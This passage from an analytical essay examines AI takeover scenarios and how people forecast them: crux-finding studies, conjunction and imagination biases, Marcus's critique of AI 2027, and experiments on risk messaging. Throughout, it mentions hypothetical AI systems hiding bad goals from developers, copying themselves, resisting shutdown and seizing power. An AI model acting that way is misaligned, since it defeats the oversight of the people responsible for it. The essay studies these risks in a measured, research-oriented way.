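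A critic can also object to what a story leaves out. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to two gradual scenarios, *Gradual Disempowerment* and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, economic disruption and lost rights build up until society collapses. Both contain plenty of feedback, but Jedlička observes that all of it makes matters worse. There is little in either scenario about feedback that slows a trend, as when job losses lead to strikes and strikes lead to rules.

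Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could affect how AI spreads. People act on what they believe about a technology, whatever its real effects, much as customers who believe their bank is failing can make it fail. They also organise against technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People may also resist simply because they feel their freedom is under threat. Countries differ in their laws and institutions, so AI may spread at different speeds and meet different opposition in Europe, China and America. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before such AI arrives, possibly including open conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has pushed out.

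The main disagreement is over whether society would push back in time. Most of Jedlička's evidence concerns whether people would push back at all, and on that he is persuasive. A smooth slide into irrelevance, with no strikes, riots or elections fought over it, would be unlike most of the history of technology. But his argument also depends on the probability of losing control even if people resist. He grants that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues suppose that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. They could accept nearly everything he says about the likelihood of resistance and still expect it to fail.

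The two sides probably disagree most about timing. A strike works while employers need the strikers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about how that need disappears. People who expect governments to treat AI as they have treated nuclear weapons will think the resistance comes early enough, while people who have fossil fuels in mind, which countries kept burning for decades after the first warnings, will think it comes too late.

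No step in either scenario is plainly wrong, so it took a critic with a background in social theory to notice the omission. The lack of detail also made it easier to miss. In a month-by-month story, Kulveit and colleagues would have had to include a general strike or an angry election and explain why it changed nothing. Jedlička could then have challenged that explanation.

### Looking for cruxes directly

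Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have tried to find cruxes without stories. Their first method was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the one they ran in April and May 2023. It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and eleven experts worried about AI. The participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. That is narrower than takeover, and one worried participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think takeover was the more likely outcome.

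The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it didn't. These are the same quantities as in the example of Anna and Ben.

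The table shows each group's median answers for six of the events. The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Worried group: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
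| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
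| US economic growth averages 4% or more a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The first event was the strongest crux. Learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical sceptic, at 0.2 per cent, and a typical worried participant, at 22.9 per cent, by roughly one percentage point, or about 5 per cent of the gap. A positive finding would push them further apart, since the worried participant would rise to 30.5 per cent and the sceptic would hardly move. The expected gap shrinks because a negative finding is more likely and would reassure the worried participant. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the question by itself, because the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities outside the laboratory.

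For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One question was whether five alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. The answer could move the worried group a long way and the sceptics not at all. Rosenberg and colleagues expect it to widen the disagreement, because the researchers will probably not halve their estimates, which would make the worried group more worried. Economic growth, which people often bring up in these debates, would change neither group's median estimate.

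Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20. Some of the worried group's change was unrelated to the project, since three participants attributed theirs to how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that nobody had applied these measures to AI forecasts before, so it is hard to say whether 5 per cent is a poor result. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much any question could be expected to move them, because someone at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1 per cent.

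The rest of the disagreement was about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, how often AI systems would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They were closer on two other questions. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group put the probability at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30.

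Most of that lies beyond 2030, which the questions don't cover but stories can. A writer can describe how society responds to an AI that has begun to outdo humans, and a sceptic can say which part of the response is wrong, but the story can't settle the matter. Participants seem to have recognised both the value of stories and their limits. When the researchers asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one worried participant mentioned the lack of a very concrete story in which everybody dies. Another mentioned that a story of how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. These complaints are compatible, since it is reasonable to want a story before taking a possibility seriously and then to want something else before calling it likely.

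Stories might also have improved the questions. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people pictured different events when they read the same words. When asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried participant might imagine it holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine something harmless that only technically met the definition. A short scenario attached to each question would at least have made them forecast the same event.

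### Conditional trees

The institute's second method comes closer to storytelling, because it produces something like a set of branching stories with a probability at every fork. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. An event had to be at least 10 per cent likely, though its probability could depend on an earlier event in the tree.

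The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their minds. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

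The top question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent would be as useful as knowing whether AI causes extinction. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28 per cent. The second-highest score, 3.6 per cent, went to a question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1 per cent of a country's population for more than a year, or by keeping 5 per cent of its adults from voting. These events could come from a story of gradual disempowerment, with thresholds added so that people can tell whether they have happened.

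These scores measure how far an answer would move one person, but a crux should also reduce disagreement between people. All eight raters were superforecasters who thought the risk was low, while the experts tended to be much more worried and put more weight on questions about alignment. McCaslin and colleagues have good evidence that interviewing people produces better questions than picking popular ones, though they admit that interviewing takes a great deal of work. They did not test whether the answers would bring the two groups closer together.

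### Disagreements that come in bundles

A critic's doubts may be connected, but both methods look for single events, as do people who ask a critic to name the step that fails. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Respondents in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Those in the other cluster expect advanced AI to be more like an agent that wants to preserve itself and gain control.

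Somebody with the first view rejects most takeover stories within a page or two, when the system acquires a goal. Even if persuaded on that point, the same reader would probably still say that the company could shut the system down. *AI 2027* and the story of Sable both explain at length how the goal arises, which is sensible if many experts stop believing the story there. The clusters are loose, however, with modest correlations and many respondents who held a mixture of views.

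Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the causation could run the other way. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

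The survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. But 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and a lack of evidence.

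A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains the disagreement. The institute's sceptics had a far better chance to learn them. They read the background material, questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, and could summarise the case for worry about as well as the people who believed it, but their median forecast hardly moved.

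## Whether vivid detail distorts judgments of probability

A story is a poor basis for estimating a probability, partly because two events together can't be more probable than either alone. Whenever both happen, each happens. This is the conjunction rule, usually written P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and people who judge the pair to be more probable than one of the events alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

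The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If a story has ten steps and each has a probability of 0.9 on that basis, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Suppose readers complain that they can't see how the AI pays for its computers, and the writer adds a step in which it makes money by trading shares. If that step also has a probability of 0.9, the total falls to about 0.31, because the story now covers only one way of getting the money, where before it covered them all. But the longer version reads better, because it answers the readers' question.

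### Poland, oil and floods

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a study of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They estimated the probability of several events in the following year. One group was asked about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension. These are geometric means, which a few very high answers can't dominate. On average, participants rated the longer story more than three times as likely as an event it contained.

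The forecasters also gave a probability of 0.22 per cent to a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent to the same drop combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller here because people who read about a collapse in oil consumption think of high prices anyway. In a similar test, 245 students gave a probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1 per cent to a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood.

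Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The results therefore show that at least one group was wrong, but not which. Perhaps the forecasters who read only about the break failed to think of Poland, so their 0.14 per cent was too low and the extra detail helped the other group.

But people make the same error when they see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., whom a health survey had picked at random, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second. When the age belonged to Mr G., an unrelated man in the same survey, the figure fell to 29 per cent. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the link between age and heart attacks. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given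 its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, pulls their answer up. A reader of a takeover story could make the same error. An AI that already ran the power stations and the weapons factories might well be able to seize power, but that is the probability of the last step given the earlier ones.

Adding a cause can also make an act seem more likely when people rank it against other possibilities. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what he might have done. Among students whose list said he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 50 per cent when the list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well,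 seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind straight away. Good storytellers look for explanations like that. In the story of Sable, the engineered disease explains why people hand their jobs to machines, and most readers probably hadn't thought of it.

Many students still made the error when money was at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered them bets on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students who played for real payoffs, 65 per cent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, although the longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does. Explanation helped more than money. When 88 other students read an argument for each choice, 76 per cent picked the correct argument.

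Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. But they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probability, partly because of conjunction errors. For example, a lawyer who fills in guesses about a motive may make a case more convincing but less likely to be true. They also thought scenarios make outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more likely than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

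That second bias can work in either direction in a takeover story. From the AI's side, the story describes a plan that succeeds, and readers may forget how many small things could have gone wrong. But a company's safety programme is also a plan. Its managers expect the tests to work, the monitors to report and the staff to act, and a story in which one of these fails may correct their optimism.

### Four effects that people run together

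At least four effects can distort a reader's judgment. Critics often attribute them all to vividness, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

A conjunction error is judging a description more probable than a less detailed one that it includes. For example, a reader might give "AI takes over after a theft and a committee vote" a higher probability than "AI takes over". Showing the two side by side may not prevent the error, as the case of Mr F. shows, but explaining why the first includes the second should help.

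The simulation heuristic is the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easier to imagine, and it can affect a judgment about a single event. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, illustrate this with two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. In their study, 96 per cent of students expected the second man to be more upset, presumably because he can more easily imagine having caught his flight. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people estimate probabilities in a similar way, by imagining how events might unfold and noticing how easily they lead to the outcome.

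They thought, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on its number of links. If so, a reader who finds no weak step in a thirty-step story may find it about as convincing as a three-step one. Yet if each step has a probability of 0.9 given the steps before it, the three-step story has a probability of 0.73 and the thirty-step story 0.04. They also expected people to overrate the likelihood of futures with dramatic turning points and underrate those that arrive through slow change, though they had no research to show it. This bias would make *AI 2027*, with its theft, whistleblower and vote, seem more likely than *Gradual Disempowerment*, whatever the merits of the two.

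There is better evidence that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Carter won, so the exercise moved only the first group's judgments towards the actual result. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Some students in each experiment also explained the imagined event, which made no further difference. So describing an outcome may be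 enough to change how probable a reader thinks it is, even without a careful account of how it comes about.

Imagined examples can also affect how people treat very small chances. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments with mock jurors in which the defendant claimed that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. Jurors took this claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

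Anchoring is the pull of a number on later estimates, and it can happen without a story. Tversky and Kahneman's earlier article *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) treats it separately from the ease of imagining things. In anchoring, people start from a relevant figure they have to hand and adjust it. The title "AI 2027" could pull someone's estimate towards that year even if they never opened the document. Making the story less vivid wouldn't fix this, but writing down one's own date before reading might.

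Neglect of unlisted alternatives means giving too little probability to whatever a story or list leaves out. It is best known from experiments on fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. A reader convinced by *AI 2027* may forget the many ordinary ways its events could stall. A reader who decides that takeover is unlikely because the story seems absurd makes the same mistake by overlooking other routes to takeover.

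### Tetlock's experts on Canada

Imagining neglected alternatives can itself distort judgments of probability, although consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* reports that the probabilities the experts gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, as they should, but that the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent afterwards.

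The experts had started with the general idea that Canada might disintegrate, then worked through particular versions of it, with Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. Each version was easy to picture and seemed to deserve some probability of its own, and the experts found it harder to keep the others in mind. One could divide every probability by 1.58, so that an outcome at 30 per cent would drop to 19. But this assumes that the experts raised every probability in the same proportion during the exercise, which is unlikely if some stories were better than others.

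The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Some of that loss was inevitable. Only one of a set of rival futures can come true, so anyone who raises the probability of all of them will mostly be raising the wrong ones. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many different ideas foxes, and those who explain most things with one big theory hedgehogs. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise foxes working on their own speciality made the largest errors. Hedgehogs erred less because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities. If the same is true of AI, takeover stories may be most misleading to open-minded specialists, who also write most of them.

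Someone who reads ten stories of AI takeover would find an inflated estimate harder to notice than Tetlock's experts did. The experts imagined futures on both sides of the question, so they could see from their total of 158 per cent that something had gone wrong. A reader who has ten detailed ways for humans to lose control, and only a vague idea of how they might keep it, can raise the probability of losing control without any visible contradiction.

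### When scenarios have helped forecasters

Other studies have found that scenarios do no harm to forecasts, or even improve them. The strongest evidence comes from the forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, or to none, before they forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which takes the difference between the forecaster's probability for each possible answer and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it, and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, saying 80 per cent for something that then happens scores 0.08, and saying 50 per cent scores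 0.5.

In the first year, the 113 forecasters with scenario training had an average score of 0.38, against 0.42 for the 152 with no training (lower is better), an improvement of about 11 per cent. Another 119 who learned general principles of probability did about equally well. These are good results for training that took no more than an hour.

The 11 per cent gain in accuracy cannot be attributed to imagining detailed futures, because the scenario training taught several skills and Chang and colleagues did not test which of them helped. The training began by teaching forecasters to give probabilities that add up properly, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do. It also taught them to question their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and avoid overcorrecting. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues looked at which principles trained forecasters said they had used, and found the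 clearest link with accuracy when forecasters compared an event with similar past cases. That evidence is weaker, since people chose which principle to use. Still, a takeover story can hardly offer such a comparison, because there have been no AI takeovers.

In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues are more optimistic about stories than their results justify. They asked 40 students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and to write scenarios for the next six months. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the forecasts. The students' first scenarios contained 176 forecasts in total, of which 44 per cent came true in time. Wicke and colleagues call scenario writing a reasonable approach to forecasting, but they had no comparison group of students who made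 forecasts without writing scenarios. They also judged 78 per cent of the forecasts to be general rather than specific, and general forecasts are easier to get right.

In their study, they gave 98.5 per cent of the scenarios the top mark for coherence, because hardly any contained a contradiction. Yet more than half of the forecasts in the first scenarios failed. Undergraduates with a few minutes' training can write a coherent story, so a reader who finds no contradiction in a takeover story has learned very little about whether it will happen.

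Stories can also fail to change the predictions of people who would rather not believe them. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment in which students wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would finish a piece of coursework. Those who wrote the worst case predicted finishing at about the same time as the others. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth did. In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when making predictions about someone else's work. If AI developers are like these students, a story in which their own company loses control of its AI may affect them less than it affects outsiders, though the experiments did not include people with a company at stake.

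Newby-Clark and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies and found that writing alternative scenarios had no consistent effect on the accuracy of predictions. It improved them in one study, made them worse in another and made no difference in two more. The effect on confidence seemed to depend on where the scenarios came from. People who made up their own alternatives became less confident in their forecasts, while people who received alternatives from a researcher became more confident. Readers of takeover stories also receive their scenarios from someone else. None of this research used stories about AI, and more recent experiments on messages about AI risk are a better guide to what readers do.

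### Marcus's objection to AI 2027

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, applies the conjunction rule to a takeover story directly. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, approves of the attempt to get people to act, but he calls the story a work of fiction whose persuasive force comes from its narrative technique. He compares its readers to people who answer Tversky and Kahneman's best-known question. It describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. His calculation goes roughly like this:

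1. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on a series of developments, among them AI agents that greatly help AI research by the end of 2025, new forms of memory and reasoning, AI systems with drives of their own, and particular political choices.
2. Each of these is a longshot. Marcus allows each a 5 per cent chance, which he considers generous, and supposes that there are eight.
3. For simplicity, the eight are independent.
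4. The story unfolds as written only if all eight happen.
5. Its probability is therefore 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

The multiplication is correct, and events are very unlikely to follow *AI 2027* in every detail. But the figure depends heavily on treating the steps as independent, which Marcus says he does only for simplicity. AI agents that are excellent at research would make most of the later technical steps more likely. If the first step has a 5 per cent chance, and each of the other seven has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined probability is 0.04 per cent. That is still small, but it is ten million times larger than Marcus's figure.

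His 5 per cent could also mean either the chance that a development happens by the date in the story or the chance that it ever happens. Marcus writes that if research agents miss their date, everything after them is delayed rather than prevented. If each step had a 60 per cent chance of happening eventually, given the others, the chance of all eight would be 1.7 per cent. A missed date would do little to settle whether AI will ever take over, as in the LessWrong dispute over the year in the title. By late 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, so 5 per cent is no longer a reasonable estimate for the research agents step.

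Marcus has a stronger point when he complains that *AI 2027* contains no serious analysis of alternatives and no probabilities for its crucial steps. Without those, readers have to judge the scenario by how plausible it feels, which is when the simulation heuristic misleads them most. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text, as wanting something concrete enough that people would "say no, that's totally wrong, and write their own thing". Rival stories would supply some of the missing alternatives, but Tetlock's results suggest that readers would then give every story too high a probability unless they also made the probabilities add up to 100%.

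### What a reader may have learned

A story can raise a reader's estimate of the chance of takeover without any fallacy if it contains a cause the reader had overlooked. Suppose a reader puts the chance of takeover at 2 per cent, then reads a story in which a company relies on copies of an AI system to monitor that same system. The reader gives this story a 3 per cent chance. The two estimates are inconsistent, so either the story's chance is less than 3 per cent, or the original estimate was too low and should now be above 3 per cent, since takeover could also happen in other ways.

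Both corrections are consistent with the conjunction rule, so the rule can't show which is right. A reader can test this by removing the names, dates and dialogue and keeping only the new cause. If "companies may use copies of a system to monitor it" still seems to justify a higher estimate the next morning, the reader has probably learned something. If the estimate falls back to 2 per cent, the storytelling had probably raised it. The forecasters in Istanbul could have applied the same test to their estimates about Poland.

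The other main reply to Marcus is that a takeover doesn't depend on any one story coming true. If there are twenty independent paths to takeover, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. So even if a critic shows that every story is 99 per cent likely to be wrong, the overall risk can still be serious. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios lead people to underrate outcomes like this, which can happen in many unlikely ways.

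However, the published stories are far from independent. All seven of Clarke and Martin's scenarios, for instance, involve highly capable, general-purpose agents, and many stories need an AI system to acquire a bad goal and hide it from its developers. Suppose all twenty paths depend on the AI doing this, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that if it does, each path has an independent 10 per cent chance of occurring. Each path still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs falls from 18 per cent to about 9. Adding more paths of this kind can never raise it above 10 per cent. Two stories that differ only in whether the AI uses a disease or a cyberattack don't count as two independent paths.

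The 1 per cent figure for each path is also a judgment about a story, and may be inflated like any other. If the true figure were 0.3 per cent, twenty independent paths would give about 6 per cent. Adding up paths therefore shows that an unlikely story doesn't mean a negligible risk, but the total is trustworthy only if someone has checked the figure for each path and how far the paths overlap.

### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

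Breaking an event into steps can also make it look much less likely than it is. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which comes to a little under 2 per cent overall. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder 2016) describes Yudkowsky's objection that Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass each stage given that he had passed all the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth may be well above 50 per cent.

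Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, shows how this could be tested before the contest was over. Once Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 per cent. Trump won, but one surprising victory can't prove that 2 per cent was a bad estimate in advance, and Arbital grants that a low figure might have been reasonable. Its objection is that the implied 25 per cent did not take into account what the first four stages had revealed.

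A second source of error is caution, because people don't like to say that anything is 97 per cent certain, and 80 per cent sounds more modest. Over ten steps, a probability of 97 per cent for each step gives a combined probability of 74 per cent, while 90 per cent gives 35 and 80 per cent gives 11. A person can therefore make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and being moderately doubtful about each. Adding the probabilities of alternative routes to the same event would correct some of this, but a list of steps usually describes only one route.

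Van Gelder suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain a seemingly contrary finding, that people don't multiply enough when they judge the probability of a chain of events. In most real chains, each success is evidence that the next is likely, so people may be partly right to lower their estimates less than they would if the steps were independent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still valid if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. The product is then the probability of the whole chain, and anyone who thinks it too low has to say which step deserves a higher figure. A sceptic who divides takeover into steps can also do the same for the opposite outcome, in which humans stay in control. That might require testers to catch a misaligned system, managers to stop using it, rivals to hold back, thieves to fail to steal it, and the replacement to be trustworthy. If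 each of these five steps has a probability of 0.7 given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a probability of about 17 per cent, and so does a five-step route to takeover with the same figures. One of the two outcomes has to happen, apart from unusual cases such as a war that ends AI development, so about 66 per cent is missing. It must belong to routes that nobody listed or to steps whose probabilities were set too low.

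## What is known about the effect on readers

Students who imagined an election result came to think it more likely, and reading a story about an AI takeover may have a similar effect. To test this, and whether the storytelling is responsible, researchers could ask several thousand people how probable a takeover is, then randomly assign each of them to read a takeover story, an article on an unrelated subject, or an argument with the same causes and steps as the story but no characters, dates or scenes. Everyone would estimate the probability again straight after reading and once more a few weeks later.

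Any difference between the story group and the argument group would then come from the storytelling, since the content is the same. The unrelated article is necessary because people often change an answer when asked twice, even if they have learned nothing. The last question would show whether the effect wears off. Researchers could also ask for the probability that humans stay in control, to see whether people's answers add up to more than 100 per cent, as Tetlock's experts' did.

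Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this on AI takeover. Existing studies leave out at least one part of it, usually the story.

### Experiments with random assignment

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, describes the closest study on this question, a very small pilot with 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel. They estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in four ways over the next hundred years. About half of them first read a short crisis scenario in which they were the American president, China was about to hand its military to a rapidly improving AI, and their advisers recommended an immediate attack. Thirty-eight per cent of these readers ordered the attack. Yet as a group they gave higher probabilities to all four kinds of cooperation than the people who had not read the scenario. They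 put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent among the others.

The four differences were between 5 and 9 points, but with about 21 people in a group, one person answering 100 per cent instead of 0 moves the average by nearly 5 points. The result justifies a larger experiment but not much more. If it holds up, a story can change beliefs about events it doesn't describe, and not in the direction its plot would suggest. The pilot had no group that read the same material presented as an argument. Field's small experiment did compare a scenario with an argument, but the two texts had different content.

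A much larger set of experiments used news headlines. Critics of talk about extinction often say it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In each of three experiments, they randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits.

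People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In one experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and a larger experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. These experiments have the best design of any described here, with large samples and a group that read nothing. But they used five headlines rather than a detailed story, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up weeks later.

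Takeover stories use language that treats software as a character. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 likes succeeding and finds the rules a nuisance. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such language on its own in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans factual articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions that differed only in whether the wording made the systems sound human. When they combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence that the wording made little or no difference to answers about humans losing control, or to answers to any of the other questions but one. So if stories do have a special effect on readers, it probably doesn't come from this kind of wording alone.

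Another 97 people in the same study read alarming articles, including an overview of catastrophic risks and a newspaper report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but the result for loss of control was inconclusive. The finding about society is more reliable because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after the reading. They asked different questions each time about testing and loss of control, which could explain some of the change, or lack of it.

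### Asking people before and after

Two studies reported larger changes but had no comparison group. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Georgiadis showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch residents. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had more effect than articles.

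The other took place at Harvard in March 2026, at an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so one of the researchers was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. They matched the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 in the room, who completed a survey both before and after the event. The question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

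The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range before the event to the 60–80 per cent range after it, but 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The group was also unusual. When researchers asked AI experts a similar question in 2023, without the condition about companies, the median answer was 5 per cent.

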